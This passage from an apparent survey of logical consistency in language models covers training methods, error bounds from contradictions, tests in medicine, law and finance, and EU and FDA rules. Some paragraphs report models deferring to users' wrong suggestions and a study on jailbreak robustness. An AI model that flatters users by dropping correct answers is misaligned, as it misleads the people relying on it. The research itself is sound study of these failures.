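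Training changes the weights, so it can improve consistency without extra queries later. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, applied it to models that compare two items, such as two summaries of the same text. They measured three properties:

- Order: the model prefers the same item when the prompt lists the two in reverse.
- Negation: the model's choice reverses when the prompt asks for the opposite relation, such as the worse summary instead of the better one.
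- Transitivity: a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The transitivity score is the share of *M* randomly chosen groups of *K* items in which the preferences contain no loop:

*s*(*K*) = (1/*M*) Σᵢ **1**[group *i* has no loop]

Five items allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of pairwise preferences, of which 120 contain no loop, so random choices would score about 12% on transitivity. A model that always chose the first item shown could score perfectly if each pair appeared in only one order, so the order test is also needed.

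Human comparisons in training data can contain loops too. The researchers' method, REPAIR, first gives each item a score:

score = (wins − losses)/number of comparisons

Suppose A beats B twice, B beats C twice, and C beats A once. The scores are 1/3 for A, 0 for B and −1/3 for C. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, so the method discards the judgment that C is better than A. It then derives every comparison the ranking implies, including A over C, and can add a negated version of each. In the experiment, this turned 14,800 comparisons into 30,900, or 61,800 with the negated versions.

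The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of summaries. The researchers made the noisy data by reversing a random 10% of the human comparisons.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity, five items | Order | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Comparisons derived from the ranking | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
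| The same, with negated versions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Ordinary training on the noisy comparisons produced most of the improvement in transitivity and order. The derived comparisons added about 3 points to each but did not bring the model's choices closer to people's. Some of that extra gain may come from removing noise the researchers had added, since the original comparisons were already 98.4% transitive.

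The negation scores are good evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another. Training that made the model more consistent in the first two respects did not improve its consistency under negation until the data included negated comparisons.

Negation is still difficult for newer models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model got the first question right, it gave the same answer to the second 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The second question is odd English, so a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake. But the models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

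Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models handle "not". The word weakens the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the model may still give it. They therefore designed a training objective that requires a larger shift in preference when the model is more confident in its original answer. This reduced repeated answers and did less damage to the models' general abilities than standard fine-tuning.

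### Training on logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fine-tuned models with a loss that depends on several answers at once, unlike the ordinary pretraining loss. For a logical rule *α*, their semantic loss is

*L* = −ln *P*(*α* holds)

The rule "if a daffodil is a flower, a daffodil is mortal" fails only if the first part is true and the second is false. If the model gives the first part a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.4, and the two are independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.78.

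Training can lower this loss by making the model more confident that a daffodil is mortal, but also by making it less confident that a daffodil is a flower. A model that assigned zero probability to a daffodil being a flower would satisfy the rule perfectly. To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues also use a version of the loss that includes known facts. If the data include the fact that a daffodil is a flower, the loss becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.02, and it reaches zero only when the model is fully confident in both statements.

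Models trained this way did better than models that relied on an external solver, and the improvement extended to facts outside the training data. They also need no solver when they answer. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, suggests that logical rules are most useful as a substitute for labelled facts when few are available. With 5% to 10% of the data, Macaw-Large was more accurate and more consistent on unseen conclusions after training with the semantic loss than after ordinary fine-tuning. With 75% of the data, the two training methods did about equally well on conclusions.

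### Training on different wordings

Models can also be trained to give more consistent answers when the wording changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares two ways to reduce this inconsistency in models that score progress on a task from images and a written instruction. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases of the instruction reduced both inconsistency and error, but each paraphrase required another query. Penalizing both variation across paraphrases and ordinary errors during training also made Qwen3-VL-4B more consistent and accurate on all three kinds of rewriting, with no extra queries afterwards. The correct scores in the training data matter because a model could eliminate variation by giving every task the same score.

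*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies a similar principle to models that use retrieved documents. It rewards a model for answering correctly and for giving answers that agree across paraphrases of the same question. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models Through Chain of Guidance* fine-tunes models on consistent pairs of questions and answers and reports that they became more than twice as consistent.

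In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to be more consistent without using an answer key. They recorded a model's response to a plain multiple-choice question, then added a misleading opinion to the question, such as "I like answer A", and trained the model to give its original response anyway. They trained on questions from three datasets and tested on a fourth, MMLU. After training, the models deferred to the user's wrong suggestion less often. Their accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, and it rose slightly for two of the Gemma models.

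This method makes existing answers more stable but does not identify which are wrong. If the model gets the plain question wrong, the method trains it to repeat that error when the user disagrees. Irpan and colleagues therefore describe the training as making good behavior more robust rather than teaching new good behavior.

They also trained the internal representations directly, by penalizing the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts. This reduced deference about as well as training on the responses did. Before training, they had tested whether the activations affect deference by copying them from a run with the plain prompt into a run with the misleading one. Copying them at every layer raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%, while copying them at a single layer raised it only to 65%. The activations therefore affect whether the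 model defers, but copying every layer does not show which information in them is responsible. Yadla's *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training* proposes a similar penalty for logically equivalent prompts with different structures.

That would come closer to the rewritings in CRTBench. Gu and Chen leave open whether training for consistency could close the gap they found without lowering accuracy.

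### Which answer should change?

When two answers conflict, training needs a target for at least one of them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had to choose such a target for models that judge whether a chatbot's response breaks any of 57 rules. In one case, the response recommended melatonin for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

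Requiring the models to give a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency in three of the six but increased it in two. The researchers therefore trained Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdict match the one implied by its separate judgments. On new scenarios, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model needs one call instead of 57, although its average reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

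Liao and colleagues point out that training the separate judgments to match the overall verdict would have been equally valid. The experiment had no answer key, so it cannot show which set of judgments was better. A single false alarm among the separate judgments is enough to imply a violation. If a judge wrongly flagged each of the 57 rules 1% of the time, independently, it would raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 44% of harmless cases. Training the overall verdict to match the separate judgments would then make the judge more consistent but too strict.

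Some of the inconsistency also came from the rules. When the researchers used a program to revise the rules and left the judge unchanged, the two best versions made 18% and 21% of the scenarios consistent and made 4% inconsistent. Both versions added explicit priorities and exceptions, which the judge previously had to supply.

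## How much consistency should a model show before it is relied on for facts?

A tester can use a model's contradictions to measure an upper limit on its accuracy without knowing any of the right answers, but answers that are consistent with each other may still be wrong.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a tester asks each yes-or-no question in two versions, such as a statement and its negation, so that the right answer to one determines the right answer to the other. If the model's two answers contradict each other, exactly one is wrong. If they are compatible, either both are right or both are wrong. Let *d* be the share of pairs with contradictory answers and *w* the share in which both answers are wrong. The average error rate over the two versions is then

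error = *d*/2 + *w*

When a model contradicts itself on a pair of questions, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Its error rate is therefore at least half the share of pairs on which it contradicts itself. For example, a model that contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs gets at least 10% of the answers wrong. The tester can find contradictions by comparing answers, but needs an answer key to find pairs where the answers are consistent but both wrong.

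The bound also gives a minimum requirement. If a task tolerates an error rate of *e* across both versions, a model that gives contradictory answers on more than 2*e* of the pairs is unsuitable. For 95% accuracy, at most 10% of the pairs may be contradictory. The bound still holds when there are more than two possible answers, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, and both can be.

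The bound does not show which version the model gets wrong. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict in 80 of 290 CRTBench families when the contrapositive replaced the original, so at least 13.8% of its answers to those two versions were wrong. It answered 98.9% of all the base questions correctly, so nearly all of these errors must have been on the contrapositives, and someone who used only the standard wordings would hardly have noticed them.

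Contradictory answers to a question and its rewriting show that at least one answer is wrong only if the question has one right answer and the rewriting preserves the meaning. If a share *d* of the pairs get contradictory answers, and a share *b* have faulty rewritings that all appear as contradictions, the tester can be sure only that the error rate is at least (*d* − *b*)/2. With 20% contradictory pairs and 6% faulty ones, the error rate is at least 7%.

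Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompting from the bench* that a model is unfit to interpret the ordinary meaning of legal texts if its answers depend on how the question is framed or don't match ordinary readers' judgments. A model with neither flaw could still be unsuitable for other reasons.

### Why agreement is not enough

Persistent errors add to *w* but not to *d*, so they pass every test that only compares answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how common they are in a medical question-answering system that asks a model each question eight times. With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The bound *d*/2 is zero for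 both groups of unanimous answers. Since the eight answers came from the same prompt, rewording the question might have exposed some of these errors.

The researchers then looked for documents that argued against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. Challenging an answer therefore gives some information about whether it is correct, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

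Rewording does not expose every persistent error either. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, put medical questions to five small models in five styles, including formal, simplified and role-play versions. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions. Across three datasets, it was more consistent than Llama 3.2 but less accurate:

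| Model | Average agreement with its own most common answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 85% to 89% | 33% to 44% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 77% to 81% | 49% to 65% |

Some of Gemma's consistency may come from a preference for a particular answer letter, since the five styles changed how the question was asked but not the order of the options.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) suggests that high consistency can be a warning sign. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, higher self-consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to known medical mistakes, after adjusting for benchmark scores. A model that applies concepts uniformly may do the same with misconceptions. But most of the variation in consistency was between models, so another difference between them could explain the result.

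### Tests in medicine, law and finance

In medicine, the main concern is that advice may depend on how a patient describes the problem. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colorful or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The label for each case was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version.

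GPT-4o matched these labels 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than the physicians (90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the cases were rewritten in a colorful tone. A rewrite can accidentally change medical facts, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewriting.

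| Rater | Overall | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians appear stable in this table largely because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians had been stable, so the models' losses are more informative. (DeepSeek's three task figures average −10.9, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.) The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had already found that changes in gender and style affected models' treatment recommendations more than people's.

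In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models the same legal questions repeatedly with identical wording. They summarized the facts and both sides' arguments from 500 US appeals court cases in which one of the judges had dissented, then asked each model 20 times per case which party should win. They set the temperature to 0, although small differences in server arithmetic can still change an answer at that setting.

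| Model | Questions on which the verdict changed at least once | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

If a model is asked the same question about a case 20 times and favors one party 14 times and the other 6, at least 6 of the answers are wrong, assuming the case has one right outcome. A lawyer who asked once would not know that the answer depended partly on chance. Claude 3.5 was far more stable than GPT-4o but no better at predicting the outcome, and both were only slightly better than a coin toss.

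Rewording affects legal answers too. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using 138 scenarios and nine forms of the question. Some forms contained "not", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. GPT-4's nine answers were compatible with one another in only 5 scenarios, and an instruction-tuned Llama 70B's in only 3. A model that answered "yes" to everything would fail every scenario, so the low counts may partly reflect a tendency to give one answer rather than changing interpretations of the policy. Either way, a party to a dispute could choose the wording that produced a favorable answer. Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, has already consulted language models about the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case.

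In a smaller test in *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rewording alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts on human rights cases, depending on the model. If each case has one right verdict, at least 7% to 12% of the answers were wrong. But the test used only 30 cases per model, so 13.8% is about four cases.

In finance, auditors may need to reproduce an answer that a company relied on. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested five models on tasks such as answering questions about company filings. At temperature 0, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time, while GPT-OSS-120B had a consistency of only 12.5%. That estimate is uncertain (3.5% to 36.0%) because each condition had just 16 runs. Identical output is a stricter standard than logical consistency, since two differently worded answers can agree, but a model can meet it by repeating a wrong answer.

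### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in credit assessment, law enforcement and medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and to inputs designed to cause mistakes.

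The article sets no numerical threshold and does not explicitly require logically consistent answers. It uses "consistently" to mean that a system maintains its accuracy and robustness over time, which a model could do while contradicting itself at a steady rate. It also refers to "inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, for instance those that arise through interaction with people. These could include changes of answer caused by a user's wording, but the article does not define the term.

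The duty to declare accuracy may be more useful. If a provider declared 95% accuracy and a customer found contradictions in 20% of question pairs, the customer could show without an answer key that the model was not 95% accurate on both wordings.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standardization committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Those standards could determine whether tests with reworded questions become routine.

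Nonbinding draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), issued in January 2025, comes closer to such a test. It recommends that manufacturers show that an AI-enabled medical device performs "predictably and reliably" by assessing how well it performs under foreseeable changes in its input and, where feasible, whether its results are repeatable.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy. A summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists ten things to test. They include robustness across repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and long conversations, and whether the device expresses uncertainty and defers to a clinician when it should. The tests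 would apply to the finished product, not to the underlying model alone. This matters because retrieval, standing instructions and other software around a model can change how consistent its answers are.

### The case for accepting some inconsistency

One objection is that human experts are inconsistent too. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that lawyers may answer the same question differently and that more than one answer may be legally defensible. All 500 cases in the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had divided the judges. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound legal analysis, only different weighing of the arguments. On questions like these, two contradictory answers need not include an error, so the *d*/2 bound does not apply.

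The physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* also disagreed with each other. When three people vote on a yes-or-no question, their average agreement with the majority is 100% if the vote is unanimous and 67% if it is split. If the physicians' score of 90.5% comes from the same three votes used to set the labels, they split on more than a quarter of the decisions.

However, this is disagreement between experts, and the fair comparison with a model that contradicts itself is how often one expert would give two different answers to the same case. The study cannot show this because each physician saw only one version of a case. A better comparison would give the same physician both versions, far enough apart that they would not recognize the case. Even if experts were no more consistent than models, a model's single confident answer to a disputed question would still hide the dispute.

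Another objection is that people can check answers before acting on them. Checking works best with a reliable source. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds, first without showing them the relevant rule and then with it. Of the 791 cases that a model got wrong at least once, 684 were wrong without the rule and right with it. Epstein supplied exactly the right clause each time, which an ordinary search might not find.

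Checking a model's answers by judgment alone is less dependable. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians were trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult it.

Some tasks also need only good average accuracy. Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate how many of its 10,000 patient complaints concern waiting times. If the true share is 30% and the model misclassifies 10% of complaints of each kind, it will report

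0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34%

Once the hospital has measured the error rate on a labelled sample, it can correct the estimate to (0.34 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10) = 30%. This estimate doesn't depend on whether a second run would misclassify the same complaints. That would matter if the hospital used the model to decide which patients to call back, because each error would then affect a particular person.

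### What a test report should contain

To let a buyer judge whether a model suits a task, a test report needs at least four figures:

- accuracy on the standard wording, measured against an answer key
- agreement across rewordings, with separate figures for paraphrases, negations and repeated runs
- worst-case accuracy, meaning the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version, along with the number of versions
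- abstentions, meaning the share of questions that the model declines to answer

No single one of these is enough. Imagine two models that each answer 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 80 | 89 |
| Right only in the standard wording | 10 | 1 |
| Right only in the rewording | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong in both | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy on the standard wording | 90% | 90% |
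| Agreement | 84% | 98% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 80% | 89% |
| Accuracy if the system answers only when both versions agree | 95% of 84 answers | 91% of 98 answers |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the models equally. Model B is better for someone who asks once in their own words, because its accuracy averages 90% over the two wordings, compared with 88% for model A. But if the system can ask each question twice and pass those with conflicting answers to a person, model A gives more accurate answers because it has fewer persistent errors. So the right amount of consistency depends on what happens when two answers conflict.

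Epstein's results show why abstentions belong in the report. These models had no access to the rules:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 93.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% | 72.4% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 68.8% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 had lower overall accuracy than Mistral Large but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it declined to answer a fifth of the questions. Epstein ran it through a different service from the other three models, which may have affected how often it declined. Abstention should also be tested with its own questions. On five questions where the official guideline gives no instruction, 82% of the models' answers gave one anyway.

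The benchmark provides much less evidence about rewording. Epstein tested rewording on only 15 questions, where consistency ranged from 67% to 93%, and a single question changes that figure by about 7 points. One general practitioner wrote the answer key, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

A report should state the number of questions too. Epstein set a standard of 95% accuracy, but even GPT-6 Astra Pro's result was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 87.1% to 96.0% on 137 questions. Wang and colleagues use an exact test for such claims, which asks how likely a model with an error rate of α would be to make no more than the observed number of errors, *E*, on *n* questions:

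*p* = P[Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *E*]

With α = 5%, a model that makes no errors needs 59 questions to bring *p* below 0.05. On 137 questions, a model can make at most two errors and still get *p* below 0.05. GPT-6 Astra Pro failed to give the right answer to ten.
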